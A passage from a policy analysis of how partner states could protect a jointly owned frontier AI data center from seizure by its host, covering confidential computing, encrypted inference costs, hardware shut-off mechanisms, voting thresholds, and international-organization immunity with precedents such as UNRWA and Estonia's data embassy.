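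Restarts are also too frequent for six governments to approve each one. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and a larger cluster would probably fail more often. Each founder would therefore need to keep its share of the key in a secure device in its own country that releases it automatically when certain conditions hold. The safety of the scheme would then depend on those conditions.

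The obvious condition for releasing a key share is proof that the chips are in a protected state, which confidential computing provides. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. The processor keeps the program in encrypted memory, with keys that the machine's operator never has. The hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chips, the commands sent over them, and the traffic among the AI chips. At launch, the hardware measures the software and signs a report of the result, a step called attestation. A distant partner can check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the software matches an approved version. The partner's device would release its share only if both checks pass.

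NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for model weights in use at up to 98 percent of normal speed, and on the newest equipment the protection covers a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors. The speed claim holds up, at least on a small scale. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on the same eight-chip machine with the protection on and off. When running a model, protection reduced throughput by 1 to 3 percent with well-chosen settings, but by 30 to 40 percent on standard software with poor settings. It reduced training throughput by 10 to 13 percent, all of it from encrypting the traffic between chips. They didn't measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect, and a large training run depends on thousands of machines. Even so, a project that spends tens of billions to share control could accept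 losing a tenth of its speed.

Asad and Grunseid assumed the security worked and measured only its overhead. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* summarizes research published in 2025 that defeated these protections given physical access to the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such attacks remain out of scope, but Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat this hardware is supposed to protect against. It is certainly the threat that matters here, because a host government would have the machines for as long as it liked, with its own laboratories and intelligence services to work on them. The partners should therefore assume that it would eventually read the weights.

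Confidential computing is still worth having because it makes covert methods harder. An administrator who gives in to pressure can no longer just copy the file, since the administrator's password doesn't open the protected memory. The host would have to tamper with hardware, which takes longer and which inspectors could notice in person or on camera.

The signature on the attestation report is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer behind it. This is also a problem if the host is the United States, because Intel and Nvidia are both American companies. If the government could secretly order them to vouch for altered software, it would not need to open the machines. Partners can reduce this risk by also requiring a signature from a second device made by a company from another country, but nobody sells one for a large AI cluster.

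A host might also get what it wants by using the joint model, without reading the weights. Its ministries and companies would presumably be legitimate users. If the host cut the cables leading out of the country, those users could keep sending requests from inside it, and the protected hardware would keep processing them. To prevent this, the approved software would need a kind of shut-off that stopped it serving anyone when it lost contact with the other partners.

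### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Cryptographers have two ways around the gap that Schneier describes. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers while they remain encrypted, so that only the holder of the key can read the result. Multi-party computation similarly hides the numbers by splitting each one among several computers that exchange messages. If either method were fast enough, physical access would no longer give the host the weights.

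The computing time required has fallen quickly but is still enormous. The table gives times for language models, which read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. An ordinary server takes tens of milliseconds to produce a token from a model with 70 billion weights.

| Task | Time | What stays hidden from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Read 128 tokens, 8 billion weights, one H100 (Fan and colleagues) | 366 seconds | The user's text |
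| Task of the same size, one H100 (You and colleagues) | 94.5 seconds | The user's text |
| Task of the same size, eight H100s (You and colleagues) | 25.3 seconds | The user's text |
| Write one token, GPT-2 small, one H100 (Kanpak and Unat) | 544 seconds | The user's text and the reply |
| Write one token, 7 billion weights, three computers (*From Models to Services*) | About 5 minutes | Text and weights, if the three don't collude |
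| Write one token, 70 billion weights, projected (Das and colleagues) | About 2 minutes to 4 hours | Varies with the method |

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the figure in September for their open-source system, Themis, which was already four and a half times faster than an earlier method on the same chip. By November, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, had cut the time for a task of that size to about a quarter with software that plans how to divide the work among chips. Both tests cover only reading the prompt. Writing the reply is slower because the model has to run again for every token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, needed nine minutes per token for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. The server can multiply encrypted data only a limited number of times before it has to run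 a slow refreshing step. Each token needed 1,072 refreshes of 0.37 seconds each, which took up nearly three-quarters of the time.

The figure for three computers in *From Models to Services* (2026) comes from a system called PUMA. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 such systems and found that only one of 1,891 pairs was directly comparable, so the rows in the table are useful for little more than orders of magnitude. The review found that encrypted inference at 70 billion weights takes 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of ordinary inference. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption at 10,000 to 100,000 times. The largest model that anyone has run under conventional full protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while ordinary models have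 passed a trillion.

Most of this work also protects users' data rather than the model's weights, which the partners in a joint project would need to hide from the host. It lets a hospital or a bank query a model without showing its documents to the company that runs the server. In the systems built by Fan and colleagues and by Kanpak and Unat, the server holds the weights in readable form. If the partners encrypted the weights too, nearly every multiplication would involve two encrypted numbers instead of one. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that this kind of multiplication takes substantially more computation. PUMA does hide the weights, but only if different parties control its three computers, so they can't all be in one host's building.

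Encrypted training is even further from being practical. At the lowest penalty in the range, a factor of 1,000, a three-month training run would take 250 years. The penalty might well fall by another factor of ten or a hundred, especially now that AI systems do much of the research, and encrypted inference on small models could then become practical. Partners who jointly train a frontier model still have to assume that its weights will be unencrypted on the chips.

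### Four ways to stop the chips

If the partners can't keep the weights from the host, they can try to disable the chips. Some proposals use a kill switch that shuts the chips down when it receives a message, so the host can keep them running by blocking that message. Others use a license that must be renewed remotely, so the chips eventually stop if the host cuts the cables.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who holds the trigger | State in 2026 | What a prepared host keeps |
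|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring license | No valid renewal by the deadline | Whoever signs renewals, from one company to a group of states | Design stage for AI chips | Full use of the chips until the deadline |
| Location check | The chip answers too late, or not at all | Whoever runs the checking servers | Optional reporting software; automatic blocking still a proposal | Everything, if the chips stay where they are |
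| Tamper response | Someone opens the casing | Nobody, because it is automatic | Common in small security devices, not on AI chips | Everything it can use with the casing closed |
| Remote kill switch | A valid command arrives | Any member, or several together | Operators can stop jobs remotely; Nvidia denies building switches into its chips | Everything, if it isolates the site first |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest design. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof casing with a second, simpler processor that has access to all data going in and out. This guard processor could enforce rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size without several states' approval, or a requirement that weights leave the casing only in encrypted form and be decrypted only on particular other chips. Anyone from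 the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set the rules. All sides could inspect the design and would monitor the factories.

Their version of a license is a compulsory update. If the guard processor hasn't installed an approved update within, say, three months, it blocks the chip. A host that seized the site the day after an update would have almost three months of full use, and one that seized it at a random moment would have six weeks on average. Even six weeks is a long time to have a very capable model. The partners could shorten the interval to a day, but then a broken cable or a failed server would idle the whole cluster. An interval of a week or two looks like a reasonable compromise, since most outages end sooner and few governments could do much with a stolen cluster in that time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara,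 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts that a license of this kind would use, including secure clocks and counters that only run forwards, which prevent anyone from reusing an old license.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Servers at known places send the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with a private key, and the servers time the exchange. If the reply comes back through a fiber-optic cable within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometers away. A slow reply is less informative, since the network may be busy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the private key as the main weak point, because whoever extracts it can sign replies from anywhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want location features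 to catch smuggled chips, which move, but a host that seizes a joint data center can leave the chips in their racks. At best, the partners would learn from a location check that the host had begun to move the chips, and a move of 50 kilometers might not show up at all.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that let customers confirm which country their chips were in. This is evidence that the technique works on current chips. But customers choose whether to install the software, and a host that controlled the site could remove it.

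Tamper response, by contrast, depends on nobody outside the building. When a sensor detects an intrusion, the casing wipes the chip's secrets, including the key the chip uses to sign reports. It could also blow thousands of microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again. Petrie and colleagues leave out a remote trigger because it would be a target for hackers. Banks have used small security modules with similar defenses for decades, but an AI chip gives off far more heat, needs liquid cooling and fast connections through the casing, and requires repairs. A host would also have many thousands of chips to practice on, so it could ruin most of them and still get the weights from one.

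Kill switches exist today only in a weak form. Whoever administers a cluster over the network can stop its jobs and lock out its users, and the partners could give each government that ability. A host that held the building could get around this by disconnecting the network, restarting the machines and loading its own software. A switch inside the chip would be harder to get around, but in August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit them. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, since the Chinese authorities had just summoned it over suspected back doors.

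It is uncertain how soon the stronger versions could be ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research. They thought one form of guard processor, however, could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against a state with good laboratories an open problem. A project that signed its treaty now would have shared keys and confidential computing from the start but would have to build the locks while the first cluster was running.

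Even if remote shut-off works perfectly, it disables only the chips that have it. A host with the weights could move them to other chips in the country. The United States has so many that losing one site would barely limit its ability to run the model, while a small state with few other large clusters couldn't run it at scale. Shut-off is therefore a much better defense against Singapore than against the United States, even though MacAskill included kill switches mainly with the United States in mind.

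### How many members should be able to stop it

MacAskill's plan leaves open whether one founding member could use the kill switches alone. Suppose any of the nine members could, and each had a 2 percent chance every year of doing so wrongly, because of a false alarm, a hacked account or an unrelated dispute. The site would then face a 17 percent chance of a wrongful shutdown each year (1 − 0.98⁹) and a 60 percent chance over five years.

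If six of the nine members have to agree, wrongful stops almost disappear, but four members can block a justified one. The host is a member and won't vote to shut down a site it has just taken, so it needs only three others to block a stop. The next table assumes that each of the other eight would support a justified stop with a probability of 70 percent, since some would be afraid of the host or unsure of the facts. Both the 70 percent and the 2 percent are invented numbers.

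| Members needed to stop the site | Wrongful stop in a given year | Justified stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 94% |
| 6 | Practically zero | 55% |

On these figures, the best threshold is two or three members, well below the six needed to decrypt the weights. The table makes every row except the first look better than it should, because it assumes that members decide independently. A forged intelligence report could mislead three governments at once, and pressure from a powerful host would silence several.

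A six-of-nine rule can work better if it governs license renewals instead of a kill switch. If renewing a license takes six signatures, four members can stop the site by not signing, which puts the project in the fourth row of the table instead of the last. A nervous government will also find it easier to delay a signature than to vote openly for a shutdown.

A mistaken shutdown costs far more if it can't be reversed. Spread over three years, the Centre for Future Generations' budget comes to about €29 million a day, so a mistaken two-day pause would waste about €58 million. Blowing the fuses would destroy superchips worth €13 billion. It makes sense to let two or three members pause the site but to require many more for anything permanent.

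MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition proposes a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. A mistake would then destroy only the chips of the member that made it. But if ownership followed equity, the United States would still have 52 percent of the original chips after every other member had destroyed its share, and the building to run them in.

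### When suppliers tried to take their equipment back

Partners might hope to do without these devices, expecting the machines to fail soon after the host loses access to spare parts, updates and engineers. The largest recent test of that expectation involved aircraft. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying several hundred planes that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The European Union gave lessors until March 28 to end their contracts. Bermuda, where Russian airlines had registered many of the planes, suspended their airworthiness certificates on March 12. Two days later, President Putin signed a law that let the airlines register the planes in Russia and keep flying them.

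More than 400 planes, worth close to $10 billion, stayed in Russia. AerCap, the Irish company that is the world's largest lessor, had 135 aircraft with Russian airlines and recovered 22, mostly at foreign airports. In September 2023 it received $645 million in an insurance settlement for 17 aircraft that Aeroflot and a subsidiary had leased. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that AerCap and other lessors had lost their planes on March 10, 2022, when the Russian government banned their export, and that the insurers who covered war risks had to pay. AerCap's award was about $1 billion. As in the Eurodif dispute, the host kept the equipment and the owners got compensation years later.

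Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying Russian airlines with parts, manuals and technical help in March 2022. The airlines took parts from grounded planes and bought others through intermediaries. Reuters found customs records of at least $1.2 billion in aircraft parts reaching Russia between May 2022 and June 2023. Passenger numbers fell from 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but returned to about 111 million by 2024. The newest planes were the worst affected. In the autumn of 2024, Russian newspapers reported that about half of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service because their engines needed repairs that only the manufacturer's network could provide.

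So withholding support did hurt, but it took two and a half years to ground half of the most delicate part of the fleet. A host that had stocked spare parts could probably run a seized cluster for most of the three to five years that AI chips last, though a growing share of the machines would break down. The model weights would not wear out. The comparison slightly understates the partners' power, because aircraft lessors in Dublin had no way to shut off an engine remotely.

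Remote locks have worked against people who weren't ready for them. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and shipped some of it to Chechnya. The dealer locked the machines remotely, so the thieves couldn't start them, but they could still sell them for parts and were reportedly looking for someone to bypass the lock.

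The most important remote shut-off, if it exists, is on chipmaking machines in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. They cost more than €200 million each, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has the most. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML could disable the machines remotely and had told this to Dutch officials who asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. The companies declined to comment, and nobody has tried the shut-off in an emergency.

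Withholding support works better against these machines than against the aircraft, because the machines need constant attention from the manufacturer. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader would find the factories inoperable, since they depend on a live connection to suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. But the remote shut-off is meant to stop an invader with little time to prepare, and the machines' present owner wants it to work. In a jointly held data center, the shut-off would have to work against the host, whose engineers would have years to study the lock, store parts and practice running the site with the cables unplugged.

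## How legal immunity for international organizations works and where it has failed

A host with enough time and engineers can probably defeat the technical locks, so the partners would also want seizure to be illegal. If an international organization owns the data center, the partners can grant the organization immunity, which exempts it from the host's courts and from measures such as search and expropriation. Governments have granted immunity to hundreds of organizations since 1945, so there is ample evidence of how it works in practice.

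### Where the protection comes from

An organization's founding treaty usually contains only a short promise of immunity. Article 105 of the UN Charter, for example, gives the UN such immunities as are "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes" in every member state. That wording leaves much open to dispute, so a general convention sets out the details for all members at once. The General Assembly of the United Nations (1946) adopted the best-known one, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. A similar treaty followed in 1947 for specialized agencies such as the International Labour Organization. Founders of new organizations have often used the two as models for their agreements with host governments, according to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), part of a reference series on international bodies.

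A headquarters agreement adds terms for a specific site. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States bars American officials from entering the headquarters district in New York without the Secretary-General's consent. It also requires American authorities to use their powers to keep the district supplied with electricity, water and telephone service.

The host then has to make these promises part of its own law, because its police and judges mostly apply national law. That law often decides the outcome of a dispute, and the host can change it alone. In the Netherlands and France, treaties rank above ordinary statutes, so a court should set aside a later law that conflicts with an organization's immunity. In the United States and Britain, courts apply a later statute if it is clear enough, even though the state then breaks its treaty.

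### What the 1946 Convention covers

People often use "immunity" for four separate protections in the Convention:

- Immunity from suit (section 2) keeps courts from hearing a case against the UN unless it agrees. Even then, they can't enforce a judgment against its property.
- Immunity of property (section 3) makes the UN's assets "immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference." It applies wherever the assets are and whoever holds them, and it binds ministries and parliaments as well as courts.
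- Inviolability of premises (also section 3) means that the host's officials may not enter without consent.
- Inviolability of archives (section 4) covers all documents that belong to the UN or that it holds, wherever they are.

A joint AI project could copy this text almost word for word. The idea predates the UN, as the charter of the Bank for International Settlements has had a similar immunity clause since 1930. But the Convention's drafters had offices, bank accounts and paper files in mind, so some of its provisions fit a data center better than others.

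| Asset | What the 1946 text would give | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No search, requisition or expropriation, and no export ban on equipment for official use | Chips that the organization rents |
| Weights | Protection as property, and probably as archives | Copies that members or contractors hold |
| Logs of who used the model | Protection as archives | Matching records at the network operator |
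| Power and network links | A ban on "interference," which arguably covers a deliberate cut-off | Any duty to supply the site |
| The organization's own staff | No legal process over official acts, and no immigration restrictions | Private threats, and charges over unrelated matters |
| Contractors' staff | Usually nothing | Orders to hand over passwords |

The chips are the easiest case if the organization owns them. Section 3 covers property "by whomsoever held," so a national institute could run the machines, as in EuroHPC, without weakening their protection. If the organization only rents computing time from a cloud company, the host can requisition the company's chips and argue that it never touched the organization's property.

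Model weights are harder to protect because a host can copy them without removing the original. Copying them is still a breach if officials had to search the organization's disks to do it, but a copy that the organization has shared may not be protected. In the 1980s, when creditors were suing the International Tin Council in London, the House of Lords held that a document lost its protection as part of the organization's archives once an authorized official had given it to an outsider. A project that gives copies of its model to members or companies should therefore state in its treaty that every copy remains the organization's protected property. Some recent treaties written for servers address data more directly.

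Contractors are probably the weakest point. Under MacAskill's plan, the organization would hire AI companies to build its models. Their engineers would not be officials of the organization or, in most cases, "experts on missions," the other group the Convention protects. A government could send a contractor a secret order like the one Britain reportedly sent to Apple, and the organization might never hear of it. The partners can reduce this risk by employing the system administrators directly. The Convention lets the Secretary-General choose which categories of staff count as officials, and a new treaty could do the same.

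A host might reasonably object to granting this much immunity. A very capable model could help someone build a weapon or attack the power grid, and under the 1946 Convention the host's safety inspectors couldn't enter the building to check. The Convention does oblige the UN to cooperate with local authorities, and to waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the UN, but the Secretary-General decides whether those conditions are met. Partners who want strong immunity would probably have to agree to an inspection procedure in return, and the host could misuse the inspections to learn how the site works.

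### American law and *Jam v. IFC*

Among host states, the details matter most for the United States, since MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power there. The general US statute on the subject, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, gives organizations that the president designates the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. In 1945 people could hardly ever sue foreign governments in American courts, but a 1976 law lets them sue over those governments' commercial activities.

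In *Jam v. IFC*, the Supreme Court decided which standard applied. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers sued the IFC in Washington, saying that the plant had ruined their water and their catch. In February 2019 the Court ruled 7–1 that organizations under the 1945 Act have only the narrower immunity that governments have today. The plaintiffs still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India.

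A data center in Virginia that sold access to its model would have no such defense, because its commercial activity would take place in the United States. Customers and suppliers could sue, and people harmed by the model could try to. A lawsuit is much less drastic than a seizure, but it gives a judge in the host country some power over the organization. The Court noted that an organization's own charter can provide broader immunity, as the 1946 Convention does for the UN.

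The 1945 Act also protects property less than the Convention does. It forbids search and confiscation and makes archives inviolable, but it doesn't mention requisition or expropriation. The president can withhold, limit or withdraw any of its protections by executive order. When President Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organization, in 1983, he left out immunity from search and confiscation. President Obama added it only in December 2009. A project that relied on the Act would be protected only as long as the president wanted it to be. For protection that a president couldn't remove alone, the partners would need a treaty with its own immunity clause and American legislation to apply it. A later Congress could still override both in American courts.

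Other host states treat immunity differently. In 1982 Italy's highest court let a landlord sue the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization over the rent for its premises in Rome. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that whether a court should respect an organization's immunity depends partly on whether people with claims against it have a reasonable alternative to the national courts. An organization with a site in Europe would therefore be wise to set up an independent tribunal for its staff and contractors.

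### What the partners can do about a breach

No police force enforces these rules. The organization normally starts by protesting, which is an easy way to let other governments know that it considers the host in breach. If its headquarters agreement provides for arbitration, either side can then ask for a tribunal, although a host that has already broken the agreement may also refuse to arbitrate.

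In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York. The UN argued that this violated its headquarters agreement with the United States, which refused to arbitrate. In April 1988 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, advised unanimously that the United States was obliged to arbitrate. No arbitration took place, but in June a federal judge in New York ruled that the law didn't apply to the mission, because Congress hadn't made clear that it meant to override the agreement. The government didn't appeal, and the mission stayed. The host's own court settled the dispute, and it could not have ruled this way if Congress had been explicit.

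Only states can be parties to ordinary cases at the International Court of Justice, so the UN can't sue or be sued there. Section 30 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations therefore has the UN request an advisory opinion, which both sides agree in advance to accept "as decisive." A new AI organization outside the UN system couldn't do this, because only UN organs and agencies that the General Assembly has authorized may request opinions. Its treaty should instead allow member states to sue the host at the Court. If the host ignored the judgment, they could go to the Security Council, but the United States, Britain and France could each veto action against themselves.

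Countermeasures are the only remedy with much force. Under general international law, a state injured by a breach may suspend obligations it owes the responsible state, as long as its response is proportionate and peaceful and ends when the breach does. Partners could suspend trade concessions or a research agreement. Stopping chip deliveries would hurt a host more, and partners may not need a legal justification for that unless they have promised to deliver. All of these measures are part of *P*, the penalties in the earlier inequality. Immunity makes *P* somewhat larger because a clear rule helps governments agree that the host is at fault, but they still have to decide to act.

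### A company has a claim for money

If the partners set up a company or joint venture instead, it would have none of these immunities. The host's courts could hear cases against it, and the host could requisition its chips under the same laws as anyone else's. The foreign owners' main protection would be investment treaties, which let investors from one country take another country's government to arbitration.

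*AI Data Center Buildout*, a note for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, counts at least 2,608 international investment agreements in force. Most forbid expropriation without prompt and adequate compensation and require "fair and equitable treatment." Investors argue that expropriation includes indirect measures, such as arbitrarily revoking a permit and making the site worthless. A city's actions can count as the state's, which helps investors whose dispute begins with a local planning office. Many treaties have exceptions for national security, and a host that seized a frontier data center would invoke them.

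Tribunals in investment treaty cases usually award money and rarely order a government to return what it took. A state that expropriates property for a public purpose and pays full compensation has normally complied with its investment treaties. The main difference under the 1946 Convention is that section 3 forbids a state to expropriate UN property even with full compensation. Partners who wanted the model itself would probably receive only money, as Iran did in the Eurodif dispute when it wanted enriched uranium.

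Many of the likely partners couldn't start such an arbitration at all. Of the eight other founders in MacAskill's plan, only South Korea has a treaty that lets its investors take the United States government to arbitration. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that EU law doesn't allow an investor from one member state to bring arbitration against another under an investment treaty between the two, so French shareholders in a German data center would have to rely on German and EU courts.

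Collecting an arbitration award can take longer than winning it. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos about $50 billion. Russia refused to pay, and more than a decade later the shareholders were still trying to seize Russian state property abroad.

### UNRWA: a breach in full view

The hardest recent test of the 1946 Convention concerns UNRWA, the UN agency that runs schools and clinics for Palestinian refugees. Israel says UNRWA employees took part in the attack of October 7, 2023, and that Hamas has infiltrated the agency. In August 2024 the UN dismissed nine staff members after an internal investigation found they might have been involved in the attack.

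In October 2024 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed two laws restricting UNRWA. One bans the agency from operating in what Israel considers its sovereign territory, including East Jerusalem, and the other bars Israeli authorities from contact with it (The Jerusalem Post, *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations*). That month UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and raised the possibility of going to the International Court of Justice (JNS). UNRWA's staff left the agency's compound in East Jerusalem in early 2025.

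On October 22, 2025, the Court found in an advisory opinion that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises in the occupied Palestinian territory, including UNRWA's, and the immunity of UN property there. Israel rejected the opinion. The General Assembly had asked for ordinary legal advice rather than using section 30, so Israel had not agreed to treat the answer as decisive.

Police and city officials entered the compound 47 days later, on December 8. According to a statement by UNRWA's head, Lazzarini (2025), they came with trucks and forklifts, cut all communications, took furniture and IT equipment, and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. Israeli officials said the operation was about unpaid property taxes. At the end of the month, the Knesset amended the legislation. The Jerusalem Post reports that the amendment provided for cutting off water, electricity, fuel and communications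 to UNRWA's properties, allowed the state to seize specific sites, and removed the agency from the Israeli law that implements the UN's immunities.

On January 8, 2026, Guterres wrote to Netanyahu again, threatening to refer Israel to the Court unless it repealed the laws and returned the property (Reuters, *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to world court*, 2026). Israeli officials dismissed the warning (Ynetnews, *UN chief warns he may refer Israel to world court*). On January 20, bulldozers demolished most of the buildings in the compound. The United Nations (2026) condemned this as a grave violation of the Convention, and the European Union's diplomatic service agreed (EEAS, *Israel/Palestine*, 2026). A week later, the power and water went off at UNRWA buildings in the Shuafat refugee camp, including schools and a health center.

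Israel next targeted the Kalandia Training Centre, a vocational school that UNRWA had run for more than 70 years. Israeli forces entered it twice during the summer and seized it on August 25. Netanyahu said Israel would not allow an organization whose employees had taken part in the massacre to operate on its territory. The UN's acting envoy, Ramiz Alakbarov, replied that the school was inviolable and that the Convention prohibited any action against it (i24NEWS, *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem*, 2026). Fourteen countries and the European Union protested (The Brussels Times, *Diplomatic coalition condemns alleged breach of UN protections in East Jerusalem*, 2026). Jerusalem was already spending more than 40 million shekels, about $11 million, to turn the site into a municipal school and community center (The Jerusalem Post, *Kafr Akab UNRWA complex to be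 renovated into new educational, community center*).

Israel's courts have not stopped any of this. Ten Palestinian residents and two human rights groups challenged the laws, but on August 3 the High Court's judges suggested that the petitioners withdraw the case because they hadn't documented harm to a specific person. The judges didn't rule on whether the laws were valid, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court questions claims of petition against UNRWA restrictions*. One judge said the laws had clearly reduced UNRWA's ability to operate, but that the agency wasn't a party to the case.

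In October, a Jerusalem court ordered a bank to pay the city about 11 million shekels ($3 million) from UNRWA's frozen account for property taxes. The Yeshiva World's *UNRWA ACCOUNT TARGETED* reports that Judge Haya Zandberg held that the agency's protection under a 1967 agreement with Israel had ended when Israel terminated the agreement, and that international commitments don't override explicit Knesset legislation. UNRWA had never formally contested the tax bills, so the debts became final. An organization that claims immunity has a reason to stay out of the host's courts, because appearing there can look like accepting their authority.

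The UN has the stronger case under the treaty. Israel bases its case on its claim to sovereignty over East Jerusalem, which the UN regards as occupied. Associated Press' *Israel must step in if it bans the UN agency* notes that the Court had already declared the occupation unlawful in July 2024. But section 3 protects UN property "wherever located," so the seizures would breach it even if the land were Israel's. The Convention also has no exception for an organization whose employees have committed crimes. Only the tax question is closer, because the UN is exempt from direct taxes but not from charges for public utilities, and Zandberg found that the agency owed money for municipal services.

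Being in the right and having wide support among states have not helped UNRWA much. Its buildings are gone and the city has the school, although a General Assembly committee backed its operations in November 2026 by 143 votes to 9, with 20 abstentions, according to WAFA's *Palestine welcomes adoption of three draft resolutions on UNRWA, refugees' property rights* (2026).

This case is unusual because the territory is disputed, there was a war, and Israel considered UNRWA an accomplice of its enemy. Switzerland or Singapore is unlikely to treat a data center this way. But the property was worth little to Israel, which acted mainly to get rid of UNRWA. In the inequality, *D* alone outweighed the penalties, which were almost entirely protests. The host of a frontier data center would have far more to gain from seizing it, and could also come to see the project as a threat if it believed the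 partners were about to use the model against it.

The legal steps would also be easy for another host to copy. Israel ended the special agreement, took the agency out of the domestic immunity law, and let its officials and courts apply ordinary rules. To make this harder, the partners could add a clause to the headquarters agreement that extends immunity for, say, two years after either side ends the agreement, giving them time to remove the chips and erase the weights. They should also prefer hosts whose courts put treaties above statutes.

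### What the quiet decades are worth

The record is nonetheless long and mostly peaceful. The UN has been in New York and Geneva since the 1940s and in Vienna and Nairobi since the 1970s, and none of those hosts has seized its offices. If about a hundred organizations have each spent fifty years in a stable country, and no host has seized a headquarters, that makes 5,000 organization-years without a seizure. The annual risk to each organization would then probably be below 0.06 percent, which is a fifth of the rate that Kobrin's count implies for foreign firms in developing countries.

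The law partly explains this record. Even Israel paid the UN $10.5 million in January 2010 for damage its forces had done to UN buildings in Gaza a year earlier, although it didn't admit liability. But a government that seized most headquarters would get only an office building and its files, and it would lose the organization and annoy every other member. It would have little reason to do so even without immunity, so the record can't show how well immunity would protect something the host badly wanted.

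The most valuable thing in UN headquarters is information, and immunity has protected it much less well than the buildings. In August 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption on the UN's internal video conferences in New York the year before. The United States left the building alone but listened to what was going on inside, although it is bound by the Convention and by a headquarters agreement that makes the district inviolable. The host of a data center could similarly copy the weights in secret without ever sending in the police.

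Immunity is more useful against measures that depend on the host's own officials and judges. If the Netherlands had granted Nexperia the protections of the 1946 Convention, the minister's order would have clearly breached the treaty, and the Amsterdam court would have had no authority to suspend the company's chief executive. A government that respects its courts would then have to change the law first, which would give the partners warning. UNRWA had more than thirteen months after the Knesset's vote before the forklifts arrived, while Wingtech had no chance to prepare for the minister's order and lost control of Nexperia within about a week of it.

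## Data embassies: servers placed under treaty protection

The 1946 Convention covers computers only because its general terms for property and archives are broad enough to include them. In June 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty that deals only with servers. Estonia now keeps copies of its most important government data in a room in Luxembourg, which the two governments call a data embassy. Luxembourg's police may not enter it without Estonia's consent. This is the closest legal precedent for running one state's computers under protection in another state's territory.

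Estonia has unusually good reasons to keep a copy of its data abroad. In 2007 cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. During the Soviet takeover of 1940, the new authorities seized the country's records, as Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* recounts. A state that fears occupation wants to keep proof of who its citizens are and who owns its land somewhere an occupier can't reach.

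Estonia's servers have been in Luxembourg since 2018. The building belongs to LuxConnect, a Luxembourg state-owned company. Estonia rents the space but owns the machines, which hold copies of the population, land and business registers, among others. They can also run the most critical government services if the systems in Estonia fail, according to e-Estonia, the Estonian government's showcase for its digital services.

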